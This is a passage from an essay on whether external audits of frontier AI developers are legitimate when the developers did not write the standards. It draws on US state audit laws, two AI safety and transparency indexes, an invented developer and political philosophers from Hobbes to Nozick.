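# Can AI developers be legitimately audited against standards they did not help write?

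## What an external audit is and where its standards come from

In an external audit of an AI developer, an independent outsider compares the developer's conduct or systems with a stated set of criteria, called the standard, and reports the result. A developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, the kind that run chatbots, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sometimes the developer wrote the standard, but often it did not, and then it can raise the authorship objection, the argument that nobody may hold a developer to a standard it neither wrote nor accepted. The strength of this objection depends partly on what auditors do and on who writes their standards.

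The case for external auditors starts from the weaknesses of self-assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes two. A developer's staff may fail to foresee the risks their systems pose to other people. And a company competing on speed and market position has a reason to narrow its safety team's questions or hurry the team's sign-off. Publishing more documents only partly helps, because many of the important details are confidential (some rightly) and take an expert to interpret. Someone independent therefore has to examine the developer from the inside, as auditors already do with company accounts. The proposal comes from several dozen researchers, some of whom work for organisations whose business is assessing AI models and so have a stake in its adoption. Their forecasts of its benefits therefore call for some caution, but this stake has little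 bearing on their definitions.

### Verifying a claim and evaluating a practice

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. The auditor uses that evidence to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. They use "frontier AI auditing" to mean a demanding version of this for developers whose models are at most a year behind the best available. It gives the auditor deep, secure access to non-public information: the model's internals, training records, governance documents and interviews with staff. It covers the whole company as well as its products, since a model can do harm even if it is never sold.

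Little auditing of this kind exists yet. Most outside assessment still relies on public information and products anyone can use. Brundage and colleagues report that when a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish.

The definition combines two activities, verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For example, if a developer states how much computing power it used to train a model, an auditor can check the figure against the developer's records. Evaluation is broader and includes any measuring, characterising or analysing of a model or the organisation that runs it.

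An evaluation on its own needs no standard. A tester can simply report that a model solved six hacking exercises out of ten. The report becomes part of an audit when someone adds that a model with these safeguards should solve no more than four, and someone has to choose that limit. This is why Brundage and colleagues insist that auditing cannot work without a meaningful set of safety and security standards to audit against. Verification, in which the auditor only checks whether the developer told the truth, mostly needs no such standard when the claim is a statement of fact, such as the computing figure. But an auditor who checks whether a developer kept its promise is comparing the developer's conduct with a standard that the developer wrote.

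The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms build these models, draws a different distinction, based on whose methods the outside assessor uses. This is easily confused with the question of who wrote the standard. In what the Forum calls confirmatory assessment, the assessor works within the developer's own approach, re-running its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. In robustness assessment, the assessor brings its own methods, for instance attacking the model's safeguards as a criminal would. The claim being tested can still be the developer's own, such as that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. A developer that dislikes unfamiliar tests may have a reasonable complaint, but it is about the method rather than who wrote the standard.

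Audits also differ in how hard the auditor looks. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at the top level the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the peak of current practice, recommend the next one as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and think the upper two are not yet feasible. The levels describe confidence in the findings, and any of them could be combined with a strict or a lax standard. A reader told that a developer passed an audit therefore still needs to know which standard it passed and how much the auditor took on trust.

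### Writing, judging and attaching consequences

Auditing a developer usually involves three acts: someone writes the standard, someone judges the developer's conduct against it, and someone attaches consequences to the result.

A single body can set the standard, assess compliance and act on the result. A campaign group, for example, can draw up a scorecard, fill it in and use the bad grades to press for a boycott. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* divides these tasks. A large developer writes its own safety framework on topics that the legislators chose, and an independent auditor reports whether it has substantially complied. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level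 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The consequences can also be much lighter. California's new law on audit standards (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates no liability merely because a developer fell short of a standard, although a court hearing a claim about harm may treat an audit as relevant evidence. Even an audit with no legal force can cost a developer money. Brundage and colleagues expect, and hope, that customers, insurers and investors will act on what auditors report.

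Separating the acts of writing a standard, judging compliance and imposing consequences helps to sort complaints. A developer that says "we never agreed to this rule" is objecting to who wrote the standard. One that says "the auditor misread our logs" is objecting to the judging, and one that says "the fine is absurd" is objecting to the consequences. A developer could make the last two complaints about a standard it had written alone, so neither is an objection to who wrote it.

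Judging a developer against a standard can, however, involve writing part of that standard. If a standard requires a developer to "test" its models but doesn't specify whether a two-hour automated check counts, the auditor has to decide, and the decision adds something to the standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have the power to define their own metrics and criteria, so that they do more than validate an approach the company picked in advance. This seems sensible, since a company could pick an approach that is easy to pass, but it also means that the auditor writes part of the standard.

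For now, two competent auditors could start from the same sentence in a standard and report different things. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey of the year's American proposals by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. It also finds little agreement about which risks are the key ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly says that without technical standards for testing what models can do, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare.

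### Four sources of standards

The most immediate source of audit standards is the developer itself. A frontier AI framework is a document, published by a developer, that describes how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. California already requires the largest developers to write one. Because the developer wrote the framework, it has typically agreed to everything in it, but it has not always agreed to let an outsider check whether it follows it.

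Industry groups and standards bodies write standards for many companies at once. A developer that joins such a body, or declares that it follows a standard, has typically agreed to the whole text, including clauses it would have written differently. A standard it adopted voluntarily can also later become a basis for law. In the United States, the best-known standard of this kind is probably the AI risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, released in 2023. The framework is entirely voluntary, but according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, state lawmakers are using it as a baseline for standards that they mean to write into law.

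When a legislature or public agency writes the criteria, those criteria bind the developer whether or not it agrees with them. The developer has typically agreed only to do business where the law applies, even if its lobbyists argued over the wording in detail.

Finally, campaigners, academics and journalists can draw up criteria and grade developers on them without being appointed by anyone. They generally work from the outside, using whatever evidence is public. The developer has typically not agreed to the criteria or to being graded.

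In practice, standards are often written partly by developers and partly by others. Illinois requires each large developer to explain how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, so a company's own framework may draw heavily on other people's work. Outside standards can also draw on developers' work. The California agency that will set criteria for auditors must consider, among many other things, standards that AI companies have published.

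### One developer, three audits

For example, Larkfield, an invented developer, has publicly promised to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before its own staff start using it. A public rule that Larkfield did not help draft requires that an outside laboratory test its models at least every six months. A campaign group also uses its own criteria to grade Larkfield once a year on whether it publishes its full test results and whether it lets independent researchers try each model before release.

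Suppose Larkfield finishes and releases two models in one year. Its staff test one in February and the other in September, each before anyone in the company uses it. The outside laboratory visits in January and next in September. Larkfield publishes summaries of its results, and it admits independent researchers for the first model only.

| Standard | Who wrote it | What the auditor finds | Result |
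| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test each model before internal use | Larkfield | Both tests came before internal use | Pass |
| Outside tests at least every six months | A public authority | Eight months between outside tests | Fail |
| Full results published, researchers admitted before every release | A campaign group | Summaries only, researchers admitted once out of twice | Poor grade |

The auditors in this story do not disagree about the facts. They could all reach these results from the same file of dates and documents, because each compares it with a different standard.

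The public rule and Larkfield's promise each catch something that the other misses, although the table may make the rule look stricter across the board. If the laboratory instead came in January, June and November, and Larkfield's engineers started using the second model in September, a week before the company tested it, Larkfield would pass under the public rule but break its own promise. The rule doesn't restrict when internal use begins, so a model that Larkfield finished the day after a laboratory visit could run inside the company for nearly six months before any outsider examined it.

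None of these results establishes whether Larkfield is safe, either. That depends on how good the tests were and what Larkfield did about the findings, which a rule about timing doesn't cover.

Larkfield's managers will probably say that their promise is the only standard that counts, because it is the only one they made. People at risk if a Larkfield model goes wrong can reply that a company that chooses its own standard can pass every audit by promising very little. They can add that they had no part in writing Larkfield's promise, just as Larkfield had no part in writing the public rule.

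### The position in December 2026

Disputes like Larkfield's mattered less while developers could decline an audit, but in 2026 American lawmakers began to change that. Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In September California passed two laws. One covers audit standards and the designation of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors whose expertise the state has recognised. The other sets up a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, 2026, *AB 1405*). In Congress, members of both parties are sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules, including independent audits (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). OpenAI, one of the companies the act would cover,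 supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill was still waiting for a vote in mid-September, when none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

No developer has yet been audited under any of these measures. The Illinois duty begins on 1 January 2028. California's law does not require developers to be audited, and the state agency has until the same date to publish its criteria for IVOs. It must first consult working groups that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Many of the standards auditors will apply are therefore still unwritten, and developers, officials and campaigners can all still try to influence them.

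## Legitimacy: the right to judge and the right to impose rules

A developer that loses the argument over a standard's wording may well call the resulting audit illegitimate. The developer could be right in one sense of the word and wrong in another. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes the two senses while discussing bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, and sociological legitimacy if people widely believe it has that right. Ruling here means issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience.

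Normative and perceived legitimacy can each exist without the other. Suppose a legislature properly sets up a testing office that does careful, even-handed work, but because of a false rumour that a rival company runs it, nobody at Larkfield, the invented developer, thinks the office has the right to judge them. The office has normative legitimacy but lacks perceived legitimacy. Now suppose the whole industry trusts a private assessor that secretly sells passing grades. Everyone believes the assessor has the right to judge, but it lacks normative legitimacy.

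Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice, because a developer that thinks its auditor is a fraud will probably hand over as little as it can. Whether helping to write the standards changes such beliefs is an empirical question, which the section on participation covers. But surveying developers could not settle whether an auditor actually has the right it claims.

### Good to have, and entitled to rule

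The political philosopher Simmons (1999) argues in *Justification and Legitimacy* that showing a state is justified takes a different kind of argument from showing it is legitimate. To justify a state is to show that having it is good, or at least acceptable, compared with doing without it. Its legitimacy depends on whether it has the right to impose duties on a particular person. Similarly, a gym may be excellent value and good for its neighbourhood, but it has no right to bill a passer-by who never joined. This distinction gives a reason to doubt that Larkfield would owe an auditor its test logs just because everyone agreed that AI audits prevent accidents.

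An institution can therefore be legitimate towards one party and not towards another. For Simmons, the difference depends on something the party has done. Fives reports in *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism* that Simmons treats respect for autonomy as a fundamental value and holds that voluntary acts can make political authority legitimate. Much of the case for outside auditing, such as the argument that a developer's staff overlook risks to other people, is a justification in Simmons's sense. Larkfield could accept all of these arguments and still ask what gives this auditor a right over this company.

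Some philosophers give good results more weight in deciding what is legitimate. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international law and institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and did not come from a free and fair agreement.

A legitimate standard can also be mistaken. Suppose the public rule that Larkfield must admit outside testers every six months is a poor one, because models change so fast that the tests should come before each release. If the authority had the right to set the interval, Larkfield still has a reason to comply while it argues for a better rule. Buchanan and Keohane call this reason content-independent because it doesn't depend on the merits of the particular rule. They argue that an institution needn't be fully just to be legitimate, because people disagree too much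 about justice for any institution to meet that requirement, and because progress towards justice needs working institutions. Similarly, if developers had a reason to comply only with correct safety standards, each would follow the ones it already believed in, and a standard would have no effect wherever people disagreed about the risk.

This tolerance has limits, since Buchanan and Keohane deny legitimacy to institutions that persist in serious injustice. Being correct does not confer authority either. A campaign group could write the best testing rule and still have no right to fine anyone for breaking it.

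### The authorship objection, premise by premise

With these distinctions in hand, the authorship objection can take a stricter form:

1. Others may hold a party only to standards that it wrote or accepted.
2. The developer neither wrote nor accepted this standard.
3. An audit holds the developer to this standard.
4. Therefore the audit is illegitimate.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

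Premise 1 has a respectable precedent in *The Social Contract* (1762), where Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that to obey a law one has given oneself is freedom. But he meant laws made by the citizens acting together. Only their founding agreement has to be unanimous, and after that a citizen who loses a vote is as bound by the law as one who wins it. His argument supports giving people who live under a law a share in making it, but it gives none of them a veto, and it is not about companies.

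The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff came closer to premise 1 in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). He argues, roughly, that adults are responsible for what they do, and that taking this responsibility seriously means deciding for oneself what one ought to do. Authority, for Wolff, is the right to command and to be obeyed, and someone who obeys a command simply because it is a command has stopped deciding for herself. He concludes that no state can have authority over people who keep their autonomy, except a direct democracy where every citizen has voted for every law. An autonomous person may still do what the law requires if she has judged for herself that she should.

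This argument is too broad to help a developer. If it defeats audit rules, it also defeats tax law and contract law, and Larkfield presumably wants courts to keep enforcing its contracts. Wolff was also writing about the autonomy of people with consciences. A company's owners and employees have that autonomy, but so do the people its models might harm, and showing that the company itself has any would take a further argument. Wolff also gives little help with the words "or accepted" in premise 1. He allowed that a promise to obey can make a state legitimate, but thought that whoever makes the promise gives up some autonomy.

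The sections on impartial judges, consent and expertise test premise 1. The sections on developers' own commitments, consent, participation and representation test premise 2, since a developer may have written or accepted more of a standard than it admits. Premise 3, that an audit holds the developer to the standard, is false of a class of audits, though it seems hard to dispute.

### Audits that nobody asked for

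Two well-known ratings grade AI developers that did not ask to be graded. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026) twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, the institute chose 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and selected seven outside experts. The experts graded nine companies from A to F against absolute performance standards, each in the areas they knew. They decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

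The companies' main chance to respond was a survey, from which they could skip any question. The institute's account of the grading mentions no step at which a company could contest a draft grade. Nobody did well:

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
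| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave the graders evidence they would otherwise have lacked, though careful companies may also be more forthcoming. Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by a hundredth of a point, so the survey could easily have decided their order.

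The second rating, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures openness rather than safety. It scored thirteen developers of foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much energy it used for training. Researchers from Stanford and three other universities wrote the indicators, and an advisory board and other AI researchers reviewed them. The research team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Only 30% agreed, down from 74% the year before, according to the project's own page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The team scored six companies without their reports, using information it gathered itself. Companies could also clarify their practices and disclose more.

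IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The drop is probably partly due to the researchers making several indicators harder and adding new companies. Even so, seven of the nine companies they scored in both years did worse.

Both ratings fit the definition of an external audit, but neither obliges a company to do anything. xAI ignored the safety survey, and nobody could make it answer. Anyone may publish a judgement of a company, just as a critic may review a film without the director's permission, because whoever publishes it puts no duty on the company and so claims no right to rule. Such a judgement can be legitimate without the developer's consent, so premise 3 fails for it.

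A defender of the objection could reply that these ratings are not audits. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that scrutiny by non-profits, journalists and academics is not conventionally called auditing. But a defender who narrows the word this way to save premise 3 must give up any complaint against ratings.

A rater does owe the companies accuracy and honesty. A critic who reviews a film without seeing it wrongs the director, whether or not the director agreed to the review. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that their official statements are true. Its report also gives OpenAI a C in the table and a C+ in the text. This is a small error, but many readers will see only the grade.

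The institute's labels are a bigger worry. One of the ten indicators behind its "information sharing" grade is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed the institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. A company could be very open about its models and still lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about policy. In practice the effect looks small. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, but it got a D. Anthropic got a B+ although none of its leaders had signed.

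The transparency index's researchers disclosed a possible conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of four researchers credited with equal contributions, took a job at Google, one of the companies they scored. They say they had finished the scores before he took the job and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

### From a grade to a licence

One difficulty with saying that raters don't rule is that Buchanan and Keohane count attaching costs to non-compliance as part of ruling, and a bad grade can impose such costs. The Future of Life Institute may even intend them, since its two-page summary of its index gives the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". News coverage adds to the pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named the four companies that had not answered the survey.

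But this loss comes from readers who find the judgement convincing and freely choose to act on it. The institute can't take away anything that belongs to Larkfield. It claims that testing the models is wise, which Larkfield is free to dispute, but not that Larkfield must test them because the institute said so. The pressure also seems fairly weak. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary by the makers of the transparency index, concludes that a company's openness depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritise it, and much less on industry-wide incentives.

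Suppose next that a hospital group reads Larkfield's grade and decides to buy only from developers that publish their full test results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) already presents such grades to business readers as information about suppliers. It says the results raise questions about vendors' governance, but warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Raji and colleagues call a check by a contractual partner a "second party" audit. Larkfield can refuse such a check and lose the sale. It had no right to the hospital group's money, so the group has imposed nothing on it. The same is largely true of an insurer that covers only developers who have outside tests every six months, as long as Larkfield can go to another insurer or carry the risk itself.

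Sometimes, though, a developer can hardly refuse. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak countries hardly join the World Trade Organization voluntarily, because staying out would hurt them so much. Similarly, if every insurer set the same condition and the law required developers to have insurance, Larkfield would in effect face a rule. The same could happen if the condition came from a customer that accounted for most of its sales, such as a national government. Imposition is therefore partly a matter of degree, and it is reasonable to say that a standard is imposed when someone makes a good result a condition of something the developer is otherwise entitled to or can't realistically do without.

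A legal duty clearly imposes a rule on developers. From 2028 a large developer in Illinois that fails to hire an auditor will risk a penalty, whether or not it accepts the law. A licence goes further, because the developer must show that it meets the rule before it can start, whereas under an ordinary legal duty the state must show that the developer broke the rule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in this way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that by early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, and that it can order recalls or withdraw an authorisation.

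In the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. The institute itself gave Anthropic a C+ that summer, which did not restrict anyone's use of the company's models. The grade only had to be accurate and honest to be legitimate, but the order also needed legal authority.

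Both indexes rely on public evidence and on what companies volunteer. By contrast, an auditor who can demand internal records imposes an obligation on the developer before reaching any result, even if the report carries no penalty. Such an audit needs either the developer's agreement or someone with the authority to compel it.

Criteria that begin as researchers' opinions can later become law. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 first edition of their index informed the transparency requirements for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. The researchers did not need the right to impose rules to publish their indicators, but the EU's legislators needed it to turn some of that work into obligations. So a developer that objects to a lack of authority should direct its complaint at whoever attached the consequences, who may not have written the criteria. The developer may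 also have less reason to object to an auditor who only reports whether it followed a lawful rule, a possibility discussed further in the argument for impartial judges.

### Governing at a distance from the voters

Some of the bodies that will judge developers are neither legislatures nor mere critics. A state-designated independent verification organization, for instance, is a private body several steps removed from any voter, yet developers may find its verdict hard to ignore. Buchanan and Keohane had a similar distance in mind when they asked what could make global institutions legitimate. They reject the consent of states as a sufficient test, since many states are themselves illegitimate, and requiring every state's consent would hand tyrannies a veto. They also reject worldwide democracy as a requirement, because the conditions for it don't exist. In place of these they propose a list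 of requirements, which applies to AI auditors roughly as follows:

| Requirement | What it means | Could an AI auditor meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ongoing democratic consent | Democratic states that respect rights continue to support the institution | Yes, if a legislature gave it the role and can take it away; a self-appointed auditor could not |
| Minimal moral acceptability | No persistent serious injustice, above all no violations of basic human rights | Yes, without much difficulty |
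| Comparative benefit | It provides something useful that no feasible alternative does much better | Possibly, but the evidence is thin |
| Integrity | Its conduct matches its declared procedures and goals | Yes, if it is as strict with large clients as with small ones |
| Accountability and transparency | The right people can see how it performs and impose sanctions | In part, since some findings have to stay secret |
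| Openness to revision | Outsiders can challenge its goals and the terms on which it answers to others | Yes, if it publishes its reasons and reviews its criteria |

Buchanan and Keohane argue that the more fully an institution meets the requirements of moral acceptability, benefit and integrity, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. In their view, an institution that falls short on one of them might still be legitimate if the alternative were bad enough.

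Comparative benefit is currently the hardest requirement for an AI auditor to meet, because no developer has yet been audited under the new American laws and the benefits are still forecasts. Integrity is achievable but easy to lose. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund went easier on borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. An auditor with few possible clients would face a similar temptation. Raji and colleagues warn that auditors in other fields have compromised their work when the audited company chose or paid them.

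An institution can also be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors. An auditor could likewise answer only to the developers that pay it. Openness helps outsiders detect this. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet, which gives buyers reason to assume the worst. An AI auditor has good reason to withhold some information, such as a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, but much less reason to withhold its criteria, its funding or the grounds for its verdict. Rost goes further and makes it a condition of legitimacy that the people bound by a decision can understand and assess the reasons for it.

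Buchanan and Keohane also doubt that an institution can vouch for itself. They want outside groups to gather and interpret information about the institution and press for changes. Unsolicited ratings could provide this kind of outside check on official auditors. If a state-designated auditor passed Larkfield in the same month that two independent indexes failed it, people would ask why the results differed.

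These requirements may not carry over to AI auditors unchanged. Keohane later adapted them to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. But Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what legitimacy requires depends partly on the communities that must accept an institution's authority, so a test designed for treaty bodies may suit a private assessor badly. In Illinois, an elected legislature has already authorised the audits, which settles much of the question of their legitimacy. The other requirements matter more where auditors fill gaps in a vague standard or where their verdicts affect people who have no vote in the state.

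Even an auditor that met every requirement would probably not satisfy Simmons. It would be an admirable institution, but none of the requirements concerns what Larkfield in particular has done to come under its authority. Buchanan and Keohane answer that some benefits are available only if everyone treats the rules as binding, which gives each party a reason to comply whatever it thinks of a particular rule. It is doubtful whether that reason amounts to a duty for a company that never agreed.

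John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose approach Simmons defends, held that even without a government, anyone may restrain a person who violates the rights of others. On this view, if Larkfield's models endanger outsiders, the right to check them doesn't depend on Larkfield's agreement. But this right covers only standards that address a real danger, and Larkfield and its neighbours may disagree about whether one exists.

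## Accepting an impartial judge without accepting a new lawmaker

Suppose Larkfield's newest model helps run a chemical plant. The people living nearby believe it could cause an accident, and Larkfield insists it couldn't. On Locke's view, the neighbours may restrain Larkfield only if they are right, so someone has to judge whether they are. That judge may not need the power to make rules, because Larkfield presumably already has a duty not to put other people's lives at serious risk, and the judge would only decide whether it had kept that duty. If Larkfield must accept such a judge whether or not it agrees, then premise 1 of the authorship objection (that others may hold a party only to standards it wrote or accepted) is false for at least some standards.

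### Nobody should judge their own case

Under an old legal maxim, no one may judge their own case. Thomas Hobbes gives two reasons for it in *Leviathan* (1651). First, people generally act for their own benefit, so a party to a dispute will lean towards itself. Second, even if one party is perfectly fair, letting it judge gives the other an equal claim to judge, and with two judges the dispute continues.

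The second reason is more awkward for a developer. Larkfield's safety team may well be honest, careful and better informed than anyone outside the company, but that addresses only the worry about bias. The neighbours can still ask why Larkfield's verdict should bind them when theirs doesn't bind Larkfield.

Hobbes also rules out any arbitrator who stands to gain more profit, honour or pleasure if one side wins. He calls this a bribe, though an unavoidable one, and thinks nobody has to trust someone who has taken it. By this test, Larkfield could reject an auditor that a rival company owns, and the neighbours could reject one that needs Larkfield's contract next year. A campaign group that raises more money when it gives bad grades would also fail.

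The maxim rules out two candidates for judge but doesn't determine who should judge instead or by what criteria. It also applies only to disputes that involve another party. If Larkfield's tests waste only Larkfield's own money, no outsider has a case against it.

### Locke: a judge needs a law

In *Second Treatise on Government* (1690), Locke imagines people living in a "state of nature", with no common government. They still have moral duties, above all not to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions, and each of them may enforce those duties against the others. Locke worries mainly about bias, remarking that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it.

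Sections 124 to 126 of the treatise, also included in the Locke selection *Of Property and Government*, list three things that these people lack: a settled, known law that everyone accepts as the measure of right and wrong; a "known and indifferent judge" (that is, an impartial one) with authority to settle disputes by that law; and, often, a power strong enough to enforce a correct sentence. Locke thought that without a judge, passion and revenge carry people too far in their own cases, while negligence makes them too lax in other people's.

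Applied to Larkfield, the argument has three premises. Larkfield already has a duty not to endanger its neighbours. Larkfield and the neighbours are both biased about whether it has kept that duty. Neither side has any reason to defer to the other's biased verdict. Both therefore have good reason to want an impartial judge, who would not add to the duty Larkfield already had.

But Locke puts the missing law first on his list, ahead of the missing judge. He thought that any reasonable person could work out the law of nature, but that people resist applying it to themselves. Because it is unwritten, someone who misquotes it is hard to correct. He therefore wanted even a legitimate government to rule by published, standing laws and not by "extemporary arbitrary decrees". An auditor told only to decide whether Larkfield is too dangerous would be issuing something close to such decrees. So Locke's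 argument gives little support to a developer that would welcome a judge but not a lawmaker.

He offers little support to the neighbours either, if they want to force Larkfield to accept a judge. Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, points out that for Locke, leaving the state of nature is prudent, but nobody may force another person to leave it. Each person has to consent, although Locke counts some consent as tacit. On this argument alone, Larkfield would be foolish to refuse an impartial judge but would not wrong anyone by refusing.

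Locke also thought that an absolute monarch, who judges his own case and commands many people, is worse than no government. An auditor that nobody could review or dismiss would be in a similar position on a smaller scale.

### Hobbes: some arbitrator, but which one?

Hobbes comes closer to establishing a duty, and his first example is an audit. In chapter 5 of *Leviathan* he considers two people who disagree about an account. Neither person's reasoning guarantees the right total, and neither does the approval of a great many people. The two must therefore agree on an arbitrator whose decision both will accept, or they will come to blows or leave the matter undecided. Hobbes has no patience with people who demand that "right reason" settle a dispute when they mean their own reason. He compares them to a card player who, after the trump suit has been turned up, wants to use as trumps whichever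 suit he holds most of.

Ten chapters later he turns this into an obligation. People can disagree about whether someone did something and whether it was against the law. Unless they agree to accept a third person's decision, they are as far from peace as ever. Everyone has an overriding reason to seek peace, so the parties to a dispute ought to submit it to an arbitrator.

The dispute between Larkfield and its neighbours is unlikely to become violent, which weakens the argument. But while the dispute is undecided, the model keeps running, so in practice Larkfield's own judgement prevails. A developer that refuses every possible arbitrator is therefore making itself the judge, even if it says it is keeping an open mind.

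Hobbes cannot supply a particular arbitrator. The parties choose one "by their own accord", so Larkfield may reject any given auditor as long as it would accept some other, and it could go on doing so for years. Robert Nozick (1974) describes the general problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Sincere people who disagree about an issue may also disagree about which procedure for settling it is fair, and then about how to settle that second disagreement.

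### Kant: neither side may decide for the other

In his 1797 legal philosophy, Immanuel Kant made the argument without relying on bias. He thought that even well-meaning people would each do what seemed right to them, regardless of anyone else's opinion, so nobody would be secure. His main example is property. Someone who claims a field is saying that everyone else has a duty to keep off it. Kant argued that one person's will can't create that duty, because everyone else's freedom would then depend on a private choice. The duty has to come from a common will, which also binds the claimant.

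The same reasoning extends to risk fairly naturally:

1. No private party may decide on its own what other people have to put up with.
2. A developer that is the only judge of whether its models are safe enough decides how much risk other people have to put up with.
3. Neighbours who stop the developer purely on their own judgement do the same thing to the developer.
4. Only a public authority that binds both sides on the same terms can settle the matter without subjecting one side to the other.
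5. Parties who can't avoid affecting each other must therefore come under such an authority, and each may compel the other to do so.

This argument establishes much more than Locke's or Hobbes's does. It makes Larkfield's agreement unnecessary, so premise 1 of the authorship objection is false wherever a company's conduct unavoidably affects others. But it gives a self-appointed auditor no added authority, because the auditor's verdict is as private as Larkfield's. Such an auditor may publish a grade but not stop a release. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) describes Kant's aim as showing that certain public powers are morally required even though private persons lack them.

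Kant's public authority includes both courts and a legislature that expresses the united will of the people, which is a problem for a developer that wants a judge without a lawmaker. He softens this a little by holding that public laws contain no duties between private persons beyond those they could already have recognised without a state. The laws make these duties definite and enforceable. On this view, a legislature that requires outside tests every six months makes Larkfield's existing duty not to endanger people more precise. Larkfield may reasonably answer that the original duty did not specify six months rather than three or twelve.

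### Nozick: people who never joined

Nozick wants to know how much authority could arise from individual rights alone, with no social contract. He imagines people without a state who hire private firms to protect them. One firm becomes dominant in each area, but some people, whom he calls independents, never join it and enforce their own rights by whatever methods they trust. He then asks what the dominant firm may do to them.

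Nozick first rejects the argument that independents owe cooperation because they benefit from what the others do. Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system, and each of them spends one day entertaining the street. After 138 days it is your turn. You have enjoyed some of the songs, but Nozick denies that you owe anyone a day. If he is right, benefiting from the public trust that audited companies have built does not by itself oblige Larkfield to accept audits.

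Danger is different. An independent who punishes people by an unreliable method puts innocent people at risk, and Nozick treats this much as he treats playing Russian roulette on someone. The potential victims may defend themselves, and they may ask their firm to do it for them. He was discussing punishment, but a developer that relies on poor tests before releasing a model also exposes others to risk. Applied to Larkfield, the argument runs:

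1. People may resist a serious risk that someone imposes on them by an unreliable procedure.
2. They may authorise an association to do this for them.
3. Larkfield uses its own tests to decide whether to expose these people to a risk.
4. So if those tests are unreliable and the risk is serious, the association may stop Larkfield from acting on them, although Larkfield never joined it.

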